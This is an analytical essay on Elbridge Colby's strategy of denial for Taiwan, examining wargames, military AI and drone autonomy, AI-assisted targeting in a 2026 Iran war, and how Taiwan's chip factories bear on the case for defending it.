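# Elbridge Colby's Strategy of Denial and the Case for AI as a US Strategic Priority

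## What is the strategy of denial, and why does it center on Taiwan?

The strategy of denial is a proposal for how the United States should keep China from dominating Asia. In *The Strategy of Denial* (2021), the American defense strategist Elbridge Colby argues that the US should build its forces and alliances chiefly so that they can defeat a Chinese attack on a member of the coalition opposing Chinese dominance. He worries most about a rapid invasion of Taiwan, the self-governing democracy of 23 million people that China claims as its own. The argument matters for AI policy because it affects what the Pentagon should buy and how much the US should risk for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips.

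Colby led work on the 2018 National Defense Strategy, the Pentagon's main statement of priorities, which shifted the focus of US planning from terrorism to China and Russia. He has run the Pentagon's policy office since April 2025 and was an architect of the 2026 National Defense Strategy. In *The Logic of America's Defense Strategy* (2026), a speech to the National War College, he restated the military part of his argument as a framework for the armed forces.

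### Denial and punishment

*Taiwan and the Dangerous Illogic of Deterrence by Denial* (Sisson, 2022) defines two basic ways to deter an attack. Deterrence by denial means convincing China that it would lose the fight, while deterrence by punishment means convincing it that, even if it won, its losses would outweigh its gains.

Suppose Beijing values Taiwan at V, thinks it has a probability p of taking it, and expects to suffer losses of C if it tries. It has reason to attack if p × V is greater than C. Denial lowers p, and punishment raises C. If V is enormous, punishment deters only if C is enormous too, whereas denial can deter at almost any V by bringing p close to zero. But denial is demanding, because when V is that high, cutting China's chances from 60 percent to 30 might not be enough to deter an attack.

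Colby thinks punishment usually demands more of the United States than it appears to. Hurting a determined opponent does not stop him from taking territory or make him give it back, and it invites him to hurt Americans in return. A contest over who can endure more pain also favors the side that cares more, which is probably the opponent in a war close to his shores.

### From Asia's economy to Taiwan

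The book's argument starts with Asia's share of the world economy. Asia produces about 40 percent of the world's output, Europe about a quarter and the US less than a fifth, according to figures from Colby cited in John Anderson's review, also titled *The Strategy of Denial*. A state with regional hegemony over Asia, meaning enough dominance to set the terms on which others trade and act, would have more power over the world economy than any rival could match. Colby expects that China would use that power to push American firms into less valuable work and make the US less able to resist Chinese pressure. He expects China to seek regional hegemony because the strongest state in a region nearly always has, and his examples include Napoleon's France and the US itself in Central America and the Caribbean.

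No Asian state, not even Japan, can hold China off alone, and Colby does not think the US can or should do it alone either. His strategy therefore relies on an anti-hegemonic coalition, a group of states that together can keep China from dominating. States need to believe that joining is safe, because a small country that expects its partners to abandon it is better off making terms with Beijing early. Colby therefore wants the US to act as the "cornerstone balancer", the strong outside power whose promise of help makes it reasonable for exposed states to join.

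China can break the coalition by discrediting that promise. It can isolate and subdue one vulnerable member, rather than fight every member at once, and let the others conclude that membership protects nobody. Some then defect, which makes the next target weaker. Colby calls this a "focused and sequential strategy", as Kelley Jhong, a US Army officer, explains in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Strategy of Denial*.

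If a broken promise can unravel the coalition, the US must choose carefully whom it promises to defend. Colby weighs what a country would add to the coalition against whether it can be defended. Japan, Australia and the Pacific islands easily qualify. Taiwan, the Philippines and South Korea are dangerously close to China, but he considers them critical and includes them among the countries the US should defend. He leaves out Mongolia and Kyrgyzstan, which would add little and be very hard for the US to defend. India would be a valuable partner, but he doesn't consider an alliance essential because India will resist Chinese domination for its own reasons. His reviewers differ on Vietnam. The online magazine UnHerd groups it with Malaysia and Thailand as countries the US should arm without promising to fight for them, while The Strategy Bridge lists it with Taiwan and the Philippines among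 the places where Colby would stop China from seizing key territory.

Colby argues that Taiwan is China's most likely first target. Beijing already claims it, and it sits close to China's main military strength. It is also part of the first island chain, the line of islands off China's coast that runs through Japan, Taiwan and the Philippines, and Colby describes it as a "cork" on Chinese power. He argues that China's best method is a fait accompli, a gain made so fast that the other side must accept it or start a costly war to reverse it. Moving fast would let China exploit its proximity and greater resolve before the US and its allies have organized a response. The Diplomatic Courier's account of the book mentions Luzon, the main island of the Philippines, as an alternative target. But in written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Elbridge Colby*,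 Colby called a rapid attempt to seize Taiwan the Pentagon's most pressing scenario.

Some critics question whether Taiwan is worth a war with a nuclear power. Sisson concludes that US interests do not justify the costs and risks of denial. Colby and Jim Mitre, his deputy on the 2018 strategy, wrote that if China controlled Taiwan, it would almost certainly turn to countries like the Philippines. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, replies that there is no evidence China wants to conquer any of them, and that it would more likely intimidate its neighbors than occupy them.

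This is a fair criticism of any forecast of one invasion after another. It does less damage to the book's main argument, since a region of intimidated neighbors is roughly what Colby means by hegemony. That argument depends on whether the neighbors would give in once Taiwan had fallen. Brookings (2026) predicts that US allies would lose faith in American commitments, and that some would accommodate China while others sought independence, perhaps with their own nuclear weapons. Only accommodation fits Colby's reasoning. A Japan with its own nuclear deterrent would be a dangerous development, but it would not obviously be easier for China to dominate. So the case for fighting rests on a guess about how frightened allies would behave, though it may well be a good one. The Australian Army Research Centre, which admires the book's discipline, still calls the claim that Taiwan is the linchpin of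 regional security contestable.

Colby has changed his position on what the US should say publicly about defending Taiwan. In 2021, as Lo reported in the *South China Morning Post*, he wanted to end "strategic ambiguity", the US practice of leaving open whether it would defend Taiwan, because he worried that Beijing might read a vague defense perimeter as a lack of resolve. By 2025 he told the Senate that the disadvantages of an explicit commitment would outweigh the benefits. *To Consider the Nomination of Mr. Elbridge A. Colby* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee's record of his confirmation hearing, records the chairman, Roger Wicker, remarking that Colby's view of Taiwan's importance seemed to have "softened considerably". In the 2026 speech, Colby did not name China or Taiwan, and spoke only of nuclear-armed major powers and of interests that are important but not existential.

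The two positions are partly compatible. If US forces could clearly defeat an invasion, Beijing might be deterred regardless of what Washington declared. But China has to consider the possibility that the US stays out when it estimates its chances of success, and the coalition is supposed to depend on its members' confidence that the US will intervene.

### The test: seize and hold

Denial defense is the military part of the strategy. Colby defines it as "denying an opponent the ability to seize and hold the key territory" of a US ally or partner. Key territory is land that would give China enough leverage to make the target's government submit. He reasons that states rarely give up their independence under partial pressure, so an aggressor generally has to take such land and keep it. The defender can therefore succeed by preventing China from either seizing the territory or holding it.

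In rough outline, China would invade Taiwan by assembling troops, ships and supplies in its coastal ports, then sending the fleet across a strait about 100 miles wide. The soldiers would be packed into vessels that missiles, submarines and aircraft can sink. Colby relies heavily on sinking them, because if enough ships are lost, China won't seize anything important. According to the description of an interview with him on the podcast site Audioboom, the primary goal is to destroy the force in transit or while it prepares on the mainland.

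Suppose instead that much of the force gets ashore and captures a port. China must still hold the ground it has seized, and its troops need ammunition, fuel and reinforcements every day, shipped across the Taiwan Strait. Taiwan's army can contain them while US and allied forces keep sinking the supply ships, until the foothold collapses. Denial fails only if the landing force takes the key territory and its supply line survives.

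If China had, to use invented numbers, a 60 percent chance of getting ashore in strength and a 50 percent chance of then staying there, its overall chance of success would be 30 percent. In reality, the two stages are not independent. Sinking a transport on the second day would also cut China's fuel deliveries on the tenth, which helps the defender, while a missile barrage that ruined US air bases in the first hours would help China at both stages. Still, the arithmetic shows why Colby thinks denial is more attainable than the dominance the US once had. The US would only have to keep China from using the strait reliably, not control it. Invasion wargames are a way to estimate how often the US would succeed.

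The US would have to act before China consolidated its hold on Taiwan, because retaking the island would be far harder than stopping a landing. Acting in time requires weapons and forces already close to Taiwan, which may themselves alarm Beijing. Colby admits that his approach could worsen a security dilemma, in which each side's defensive measures look like threats to the other. He thinks this is manageable as long as the US clearly aims only to deny China hegemony, not to dismember it or change its government. Responsible Statecraft (2021) responds that for Beijing, putting Taiwan inside an American defense perimeter may already count as dismembering China.

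*The Risks of Rushing to Denial in the Taiwan Strait*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, warns about the pace of a denial buildup. Denial is supposed to threaten an opponent less than punishment does, but the paper disputes that this holds where the security of China, Taiwan and the US is so closely entangled. A half-finished buildup might even give China a reason to act before the rest arrives. Colby can reply that China is preparing regardless, since Xi Jinping had already told his military to be ready for an operation against Taiwan by 2027. That is a good reason to build defenses, but it does not show that Beijing will see them as defensive, as Colby's answer to the security dilemma requires.

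### Who has to escalate

If a Chinese landing on Taiwan fails, China can accept the failure, perhaps presenting it at home as some sort of success, or it can widen the war. Colby calls this the burden of escalation, and denial appeals to him largely because it puts that burden on the attacker. If the landing succeeds, the burden shifts to Washington, which must accept the loss or escalate to reverse it.

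In *The Strategy of Denial*, Colby accepts that China's nuclear weapons could threaten America's survival, so he wants any war between the two countries to stay limited. His examples of limits include no use of nuclear weapons, no attacks on civilian targets, no permanent seizures of territory and no toppling of governments. Each side would have a reason to respect these limits, because an unlimited war could destroy either country.

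The argument's weak point is the idea that China's leaders could live with defeat. Colby says in the speech that a beaten aggressor can accept failure without giving up core interests "such as national survival", but earlier he says that an opponent fighting near home may see the war as bound up with legitimacy and "political survival". China would survive losing a war over Taiwan, but its leaders, who would decide whether to escalate, might not expect to stay in office. Striking the invasion fleet in port would also mean attacking the Chinese mainland, which could make the war harder to limit. Colby never claims that denial makes nuclear war impossible, only that an aggressor who has failed to gain something is safer to face than one who must be forced to give it up. That seems right, but nobody knows how to measure the risk that remains.

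A failed landing would not necessarily end the fighting. The American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank, expects that China would probably fight on. It therefore wants plans for a long war of attrition that include blocking China's sea routes, with help from countries that are now nonaligned, such as Indonesia and India. Colby concedes that the war could continue. He says political leaders might let it run its course or might want "selective" attacks that make continuing more painful for China. He thus accepts punishment as a supplement to denial at this stage, though he rejects it as the main strategy.

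Colby calls the last piece a binding strategy. In the book, it applies chiefly when denial has failed and China has seized and held an ally's territory. The coalition would then fight in a way that pushes China to frighten and anger other states, so that they become willing to make the large sacrifices needed to retake the territory. For instance, if US aircraft operate from Japan, China must either leave those bases alone or attack Japan and bring it fully into the war. In the speech, the binding strategy operates alongside denial from the start.

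The Strategy Bridge objects that China might stop after taking Taiwan, behave moderately and rely on trade and diplomacy. It would then be hard to persuade anyone that China was a threat worth a second, bloodier campaign. The binding strategy works best against a clumsy opponent, which is odd because Colby tells planners to prepare for China's best strategy.

### What if China blockades instead?

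China might also try to cut Taiwan off without invading. The Hoover Institution, summarizing Eyck Freymann's book *Defending Taiwan*, rates a "quarantine" or similar pressure short of war as more dangerous than an invasion. In a quarantine, China would stop ships but call it law enforcement in its own waters, whereas a blockade is an act of war. Colby argues that states seldom surrender to partial pressure, so a blockade would probably fail to give China control of the island.

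In *Lights Out?*, Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2025) describe 26 CSIS wargames that simulated a Chinese blockade of Taiwan in 2028, with four levels of escalation for each side. China could board ships using its coast guard and maritime militia, use submarines and mines, openly attack ships and their escorts offshore, or widen the war to Taiwan itself, the US and possibly Japan. Taiwan could keep its forces close to its own coast or send them out against the blockaders. The US could join the fighting inside the blockade zone or strike beyond it, including on the Chinese mainland. In 21 games the designers fixed the levels in advance, and in the other five the players chose their own. Models then calculated week by week which merchant ships were available, how much cargo got through, and how that affected Taiwan's economy and society.

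Energy was Taiwan's weak point. Natural gas ran out in about 10 days in every scenario, and without resupply coal lasted seven weeks and oil lasted 20 weeks. Food was not a problem. Taiwan's military could defeat a blockade enforced only by China's coast guard and militia. But it lost 40 percent of inbound ships when China used submarines and mines, even with a maximum effort and fresh American munitions. Once China used military force, the US had to join the fighting or accept Taiwan's capitulation on Chinese terms.

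When the US did join, convoys kept Taiwan supplied in most scenarios, but losses were heavy. In CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025), the designers described a game in which China attacked ships offshore and the US escorted convoys. Taiwan's electricity output fell to 35 percent of its peacetime level but recovered fully within the 20 weeks. Taiwan and the US lost more than a hundred merchant ships, both sides lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships, and casualties ran into the thousands. In two of the five free-play games, the fighting escalated to general war, and missiles hit the Chinese mainland, Guam and Japan.

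Some of the games' results support Colby's argument. A blockade proved demanding and risky for China, and Cancian and colleagues also judge it a poor prelude to invasion because it alerts other countries and can use up forces that China would need for a landing. But the games do not test his main claim, that Taiwan would refuse to submit. The designers assumed that Taiwan resists, named no winners and excluded nuclear weapons. They measured whether the island could get enough food and power, but not how long its people would tolerate blackouts.

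China can also begin a blockade by boarding a few freighters, leaving Washington to decide whether to start shooting. Jennifer Kavanagh of the think tank Defense Priorities pointed out at the CSIS launch that allies might not see ships detouring around Taiwan as a threat to themselves, which would make a coalition hard to assemble. But Cancian and colleagues suggest that the US could wait a week or two before using force, a delay that might be fatal in an invasion. A blockade and an invasion also call for different equipment. Ground-based antiship missiles and sea mines suit Taiwan's defense against a landing, whereas breaking a blockade takes surface ships, aircraft and a large reserve of merchant vessels. A force designed strictly to counter a seize-and-hold attack would be short of them.

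### AI and chips in Colby's argument

Colby's argument, which runs from Asia's economy to the defense of Taiwan, doesn't depend on AI or semiconductors at any step. Neither technology appears in his book's twelve chapter titles, which cover alliances, the defense perimeter, limited war and China's best strategy. John Anderson's review lists chips among the reasons Taiwan matters, but without the page reference it gives for most other points, so this may be Anderson's addition. In the 2026 speech, Colby mentioned neither AI nor chips, and he left the officers in the audience to work out "how to make denial work in practice".

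## Does stopping an invasion of Taiwan require heavy investment in military AI?

Stopping an invasion would require some military AI for tasks such as finding targets, planning, and steering drones or weapons. But much of that AI is modest software inside a weapon, and the missiles, drones and factories probably cost far more than the software.

To keep China from seizing and holding Taiwan, US and Taiwanese forces would have to find a fleet of hundreds of ships, work out which ones carry troops and supplies, and sink enough of them within days. Meanwhile, Chinese missiles would hit their airfields, and Chinese jammers would disrupt radio links and satellite navigation.

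The best-known public simulation of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan is *The First Battle of the Next War*, a wargame that CSIS ran 24 times and published in January 2023. In most scenarios the US, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion, but they lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of troops. According to Task & Purpose's *War game shows just how brutal China’s battle for Taiwan would be*, they usually won because Taiwan's army slowed the Chinese advance while US and Japanese air and naval forces disrupted its supplies, though Chinese missiles badly damaged air bases in Japan. CSIS recommended that the US build on what had worked, such as long-range missiles and submarine attacks, and make its airfields less vulnerable. It also warned, as the South China Morning Post reported, that there would be no "Ukraine model", in which Washington sends weapons but no troops.

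Players typically used up the entire US stock of about 450 Long Range Anti-Ship Missiles (LRASMs) within the first week. The LRASM was the US weapon best suited to sinking the invasion fleet from a safe distance. CSIS's later blockade game posed a different problem, so it does not update these results. But Doshi, Dumbacher and colleagues (2026) argue in *Out of Ammo*, a Council on Foreign Relations report, that the US still lacks the weapons it would need, and that the 2026 war with Iran has made the shortage worse.

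The allies usually won the game without any great advance in AI, but they ran out of their best missiles while there were still ships to hit. AI would help most if it made each missile more effective or let cheap drones replace some of the missiles.

### What AI would do in the strait

Satellites, patrol aircraft and drones would produce far more images of the strait than analysts could look at. Image-recognition software can flag the ships in them, using specialized models trained on photographs and radar returns. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, aren't needed for this but might help later, when staff combine the images with intercepted messages and older intelligence reports. Civilian ferries are a hard case because some might carry troops while others sail empty as decoys.

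Commanders then have to match weapons to targets, which mathematicians call the weapon-target assignment problem. Suppose, as an invented example, that the defenders have 40 missiles to fire at 20 transports, and that each missile has a 50 percent chance of sinking its target. If a planner sends two missiles at each ship, each ship has a 25 percent chance of surviving, and on average 15 sink. If each missile instead goes to a random transport, some ships get four missiles and others none, and the average falls to about 12.7. Sinking 15 that way would take about 55 missiles, so coordination saves roughly 15 missiles in this example.

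Identifying the transports helps even more. If the 20 transports sail among 40 escorts and decoys that the missiles cannot distinguish from them, 40 missiles spread across the 60 ships sink fewer than seven transports. Ordinary optimization software can match missiles to targets, but only if the sensors and recognition models have labeled the ships correctly.

Jamming can cut the video link that a pilot uses to steer a drone. The drone is then useless unless onboard software can recognize a ship and keep aiming at it. Over land, such software can also navigate by comparing camera images with stored maps, but open water has no landmarks, so the drone must rely on motion sensors until it detects the fleet. The software's AI models have to be small because a cheap drone has little power to spare and cannot reach a data center through jamming.

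Coordinating hundreds of cheap drones is also an assignment problem, but without a reliable central planner. Neighboring drones can exchange short messages to spread themselves across the targets. If those messages fail too, the drones can follow rules their operators set before launch, such as keeping each group to its own sector. The software needs little computing power, but testing it against realistic jamming could be expensive.

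Frontier models seem most useful for planning supply. Staff must decide where to store missiles before a war, which runways to repair first and how to reroute ships when a port closes. They work away from the front with plenty of computing power, and a mistake they catch in a draft plan does little harm.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 covers both large and small models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, Swarm Forge, pairs elite units with technologists to try out new ways of fighting with AI, and another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management. Hegseth also wanted the newest commercial models to reach the military within 30 days of public release. But Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, warns that rivals can harvest the logic of publicly released models through distillation, which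 means training their own model on a stronger model's answers, without breaking into any Pentagon system. If that is right, a secret library of Chinese ships' radar signatures might give the US a more lasting advantage than early access to a better commercial model.

### Replicator, Hellscape and the money

The Biden administration announced the Replicator initiative in 2023 to field thousands of low-cost autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the August 2025 deadline, it had delivered hundreds, according to press reports at the time. Doshi and colleagues still credit it with opening a path for later purchases.

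The best-known plan for using such systems is "Hellscape". Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, wanted to turn the strait into "an unmanned hellscape" and make Chinese forces miserable for a month, as FlightGlobal reported. The aim was to buy time. *Hellscape for Taiwan* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), adapts the idea for Taiwan's own forces.

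Their defense has four zones, the outermost beginning about 80 kilometers from Taiwan's coast, according to the Ukrainian site Hvylya. War on the Rocks' *Hellscape Taiwan* (2026) describes an imagined attack there in 2029. Underwater vehicles blow up against troop transports, forcing Chinese destroyers to switch to antisubmarine work. Moments later, hundreds of cheap drones arrive from every direction, mixed with decoys and antiship cruise missiles. A ship's crew may run out of interceptors if it fires at everything, or respond too late if it tries to identify each object first. CNAS's *Embracing a Hellscape Strategy to Defend Taiwan* (2026) adds artillery, mines and mobile air defenses on land. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that Pettyjohn and Campbell want drones that can operate while China is trying to disrupt communications. The plan therefore depends on onboard autonomy.

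West Point's Modern War Institute calls the strategy "creative and brilliant" at the operational level and reads it as an argument that Taiwan could guarantee its own security. That claim goes well beyond the result of the CSIS invasion game, which the allies won with direct American help. It also depends on drones, most of which Taiwan has not bought.

The US is investing heavily in drones. Congress's 2025 budget law set aside at least $7.7 billion to scale up cheap precision weapons quickly, Doshi and colleagues report, though by August 2026 the Pentagon had spent less than 10 percent of the law's money for such weapons. A $1 billion program called Gauntlets is meant to buy 300,000 short-range drones and lower the price to $2,300 each. The latest budget request includes $53.6 billion for drones and defenses against them. Only part of this money is investment in AI, since it must also pay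 for airframes, engines, explosives and interceptors.

Hegseth has also reorganized the offices that buy and use drones. In June 2026 he created a single manager for unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). The manager can direct the services to move money between programs. In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. He took the lesson of Ukraine to be that armies need a system built to adapt, "not that one type of drone wins wars" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Each service will set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

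The command is still mostly a plan. A November 30 memo calls for talks with Congress by the end of December and the nomination of a commander by January 7, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A command of this kind needs legislation, but the memo's signatories wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. They expect the command to begin operating by October 2027, late in the year that Xi set as his military's deadline.

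### Taiwan's own readiness

Despite Taiwan's chip industry, its military has barely begun to use AI. In *Taiwan's Tech Hurdles Threaten Military Capability and Potential Coalition Defense*, Chao and Bresnick (2026) reviewed the nearly 50 AI articles that Taiwan's military journals and its defense ministry's think tank had published since 2023. Only about a third dealt with the problems Taiwan faces in using AI. The same publications ran almost 90 articles on unmanned systems.

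The Taiwanese experts identified barriers in governance, digital infrastructure, data, cybersecurity, cooperation with civilian firms, and talent. The ministry has an AI office that works on buying applications such as image recognition and cyber defense, but it has no unified AI framework or common technical standards. As a result, each service might build systems that cannot share data with the others or with American forces. This could matter more than the quality of any single model, because the defense depends on many launchers dividing up targets in one invasion fleet. Chao and Bresnick want the AI office to concentrate on rules and priorities for the whole force rather than adoption alone.

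Taiwan has made more progress on drones, at least in its plans. The government proposed buying more than 200,000 aerial drones and 1,000 drone boats, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. think tank calls for 'hellscape' drone strategy for Taiwan*. But in May the opposition-controlled legislature passed a special defense budget without money for drones. In August it approved a separate $2 billion for drones in the general budget, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2026). It later passed a bill that requires the government to seek approval for military drone spending every year, although the government had wanted a six-year budget. ChinaTalk notes that this creates uncertainty for potential investors in Taiwan's drone industry. Breaking Defense (2026) reported a CNAS warning that Taiwan lacks the industry to build drones at scale. CNAS also criticized Taiwan for spending most of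 its defense budget on large, prestigious weapons.

### What Colby has said about technology

Colby has not argued that denial requires heavy spending on AI. In 2025 the Senate Armed Services Committee listed 14 critical technologies, including "trusted AI and autonomy", and asked him which technologies would have the greatest military impact. He replied that he could not give "a definitive assessment" and ranked none of them. When the committee asked where US technological advantages were eroding, he answered "more or less across the board".

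He was equally reluctant to pick investments for the Pacific. He wrote that the US could not have "a single-threaded solution" to China's military challenge and would need a variety of forces, concepts and locations. He was more definite about older kinds of military power, wanting the US to build more attack submarines and praising ground forces along the first island chain because they are hard to dislodge. The closest he came to endorsing AI was a remark that modern data-analysis tools are "highly useful" in the Pentagon's planning.

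Nominees have good reasons to avoid committing themselves, so Colby's answers reveal little about his private view of AI. His 2026 speech reveals no more. But his warning counts against treating AI as the one capability that makes denial work.

### Drones, missiles and submarines

LUCAS, an American drone that copies the basic design of Iran's Shahed-136, is a good test case for what cheap weapons can do. Doshi and colleagues say it costs $35,000, has a range of roughly 2,000 kilometers and carries a payload of 50 to 150 kilograms. It could reach the strait from Okinawa or the northern Philippines, but not from Guam, which is about 2,700 kilometers from Taiwan.

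It is also slow. A Shahed cruises at about 185 kilometers an hour, so a similar drone would need around four hours to fly from Okinawa to the strait. In that time, a ship at 15 knots covers about 110 kilometers, or most of the crossing. Someone would have to send the drone new coordinates through the jamming, or it would have to find the ship by itself. Cheap, slow weapons therefore need good onboard AI more than fast missiles do.

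On price alone, drones can fail very often and still be worth buying. If a $3 million missile, roughly the price of an LRASM, has a 50 percent chance of sinking a transport, each sinking costs an average of $6 million. Drones at $35,000 each match that if about one in 170 sinks a ship. But a small warhead may only damage a large transport, however many get through, and launching 170 drones takes crews, trucks and storage space within range of Chinese missiles.

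Submarines can attack without first getting past China's air defenses, and Doshi and colleagues think the US is still ahead of China under water. They accept that the US needs traditional weapons to fight ships and aircraft, and they want a mixture of expensive and cheap ones. They argue for drones mainly because shipyards and missile factories cannot expand fast enough to supply the necessary firepower within two years. For a war in 2028, that seems a better argument than cost per ship, but it would be much weaker for a war in the late 2030s, because new submarines could be ready by then.

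Some useful purchases need no new AI. The Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative think tank, noted that Taiwan was spending more than $1 billion to mass-produce its Hsiung-Feng III antiship missile, and recommended naval mines. CSIS's *Is the United States Prepared for a War with China?* estimates that the US and Taiwan need hundreds of thousands of small, expendable drones. It also describes a backlog of about $32 billion in American arms for Taiwan, including Harpoon coastal defense missiles. Delivering the Harpoons would improve denial fairly directly.

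China can automate too. CNAS found that China's large drone fleet could give it an edge in a war over Taiwan, according to FlightGlobal's summary of the analysis. In *Countering the Swarm*, Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026) expect drones to threaten US forces in any future conflict. Chinese drones could search for the mobile launchers that Taiwan hopes to hide, and AI-guided interceptors could wear down a Hellscape attack. AI might also help China interfere with the American response from a distance. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a CSIS exercise in July 2026 in which members of Congress had to respond to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on US infrastructure.

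This competition is a reason to keep spending on AI even if AI never gives the US a decisive advantage. Falling behind could hurt the US, particularly in defending bases against drones. It is hard to say how much spending this justifies, because nobody outside the two militaries knows how well either side's systems work under heavy jamming.

### Maven in the Iran war

The war that the US and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026 was the largest recent test of AI targeting. Palantir's Maven system, which uses AI to help find and select targets, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

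Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude played in the strike.

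The campaign suggests that software can help a military process targets very quickly. But the number of targets struck measures output, and is little evidence that they were the right ones. The campaign is also weak evidence about a strait crossing. Planners can list buildings months before a war, but ships move, travel in groups and may carry decoys. The US and Israel chose when to attack Iran, whereas China would choose when to invade Taiwan and could begin by attacking the satellites, networks and airfields that a system like Maven depends on. China could also jam and bombard US forces on a far larger scale than Iran could.

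If outdated intelligence did cause the Minab strike, though, the same error could occur at sea. A ferry that carried soldiers in the morning might carry civilians or wounded men that evening, and a drone with no radio link cannot receive a correction. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress urges Congress to write safety, ethical and legal protections into the 2027 defense bill. Requiring a human to approve every strike would be practical for a missile battery with working communications, but a drone built to keep attacking after jamming cuts its link could not receive that approval.

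## Do Taiwan's chip factories strengthen the case for defending it?

Taiwan's chip factories give the United States an extra reason to defend the island, because American AI companies cannot yet get enough advanced chips anywhere else. That reason will weaken if production keeps moving out of Taiwan, but Colby's argument does not depend on it. It is much less clear whether the factories make a Chinese attack less likely.

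### Why AI depends on Taiwan

American companies design most of the leading AI chips but do not make them. Nvidia and AMD rely on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker. OpenAI also chose TSMC to make Jalapeño, its first in-house AI chip. American companies also depend on Taiwan for the servers that hold these chips. Nvidia's new Vera Rubin platform uses 150 suppliers in Taiwan, as Sherry Hsiao notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (2026).

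High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, brought in 66 percent of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Chipmakers label each generation in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer generations. The 3- and 5-nanometer generations made up 63 percent of TSMC's sales of wafers, the silicon discs on which it prints chips. The newest generation, 2 nanometers, made up only 3 percent but is growing quickly. TSMC is expanding its production this year at five factories in the Taiwanese cities of Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, the Taipei Times reported.

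Taiwan's share of the world's advanced chip production depends on which chips count as advanced. Fortune (2025) put it at more than 90 percent. Oxford Analytica's *Taiwan's semiconductor industry faces uncertainty abroad and structural constraints at home* counts all chips at 10 nanometers and below, and puts Taiwan's share at 69 percent in 2022 and a projected 58 percent by 2030. The research firm TrendForce expects about 55 percent by 2030, according to SemiMedia.

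### What is moving to Arizona

TSMC has committed $265 billion to Arizona, including $100 billion added in July 2026. Its first factory there has made 4-nanometer chips in volume since late 2024. The second should start volume production of 3-nanometer chips in the second half of 2027, and the third should reach 2 nanometers by the end of the decade, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). TSMC broke ground on the fifth on December 4 without giving a production date. A factory still needs much more work after its building is finished. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported that TSMC completed the structure of the second plant in 2025 but was not due to start moving equipment in until the last quarter of 2026.

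Packaging, which joins an AI processor to the fast memory it needs, is further behind. TSMC only began early work on its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) write in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that until such plants open, even chips made in Arizona have to go to Taiwan for packaging. They doubt that the US can achieve meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

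TSMC is also building 13 factories in Taiwan for leading-edge chips and packaging. President Trump expects the US to have half of the chipmaking business by 2029, but Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, thinks the US is unlikely to match TSMC's capacity in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026).

Suppose the world makes 100 advanced chips a year. At Taiwan's 69 percent share, Oxford Analytica's most recent measured figure, losing the island would leave 31. At the 58 percent projected for 2030, it would leave 42. But if world output also doubled by then, Taiwan would be making 116 chips, more than the whole world makes now. So the US could diversify its supply and still stand to lose more chips. The 90 percent figure and the 55 percent forecast may not count the same chips, so the much steeper decline they suggest may be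 misleading.

A case for defending Taiwan that rested only on chips would therefore be somewhat weaker by 2030. It could become much weaker in the following decade if the later Arizona factories open and TSMC also moves enough packaging and research there.

### The American stake

In November 2026 Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the US cannot win its AI competition with China without Taiwan. The State Department responded by praising Taiwan and welcoming TSMC's extra $100 billion investment in American factories, according to China Money Network's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026). Those factories will gradually reduce the dependence Lin described.

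Estimates of what a war over Taiwan would cost are large and hard to compare. *Ten More for Taiwan*, a report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cites one study in which losing Taiwan's chips would push the US into an "immediate Great Depression" and another that puts the damage from a conflict at $10 trillion, or 10 percent of world output, in a single year. The report does not explain how either study reached its estimate. The second estimate is also broader than the first, since a war would presumably disrupt shipping, finance and trade with China as well as the chip supply.

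Michèle Flournoy, a former US under secretary of defense, gave a lower figure on a panel in 2023, saying that destroying TSMC would have a $2 trillion impact on the world economy in the first year. In the Great Depression, American output fell by more than a quarter over several years. A fall of that size today would cost the US alone more than $7 trillion a year, so the depression estimate and Flournoy's cannot both be close to right. The loss would clearly be severe, but these estimates are too rough to show how much risk of war is worth taking to prevent it.

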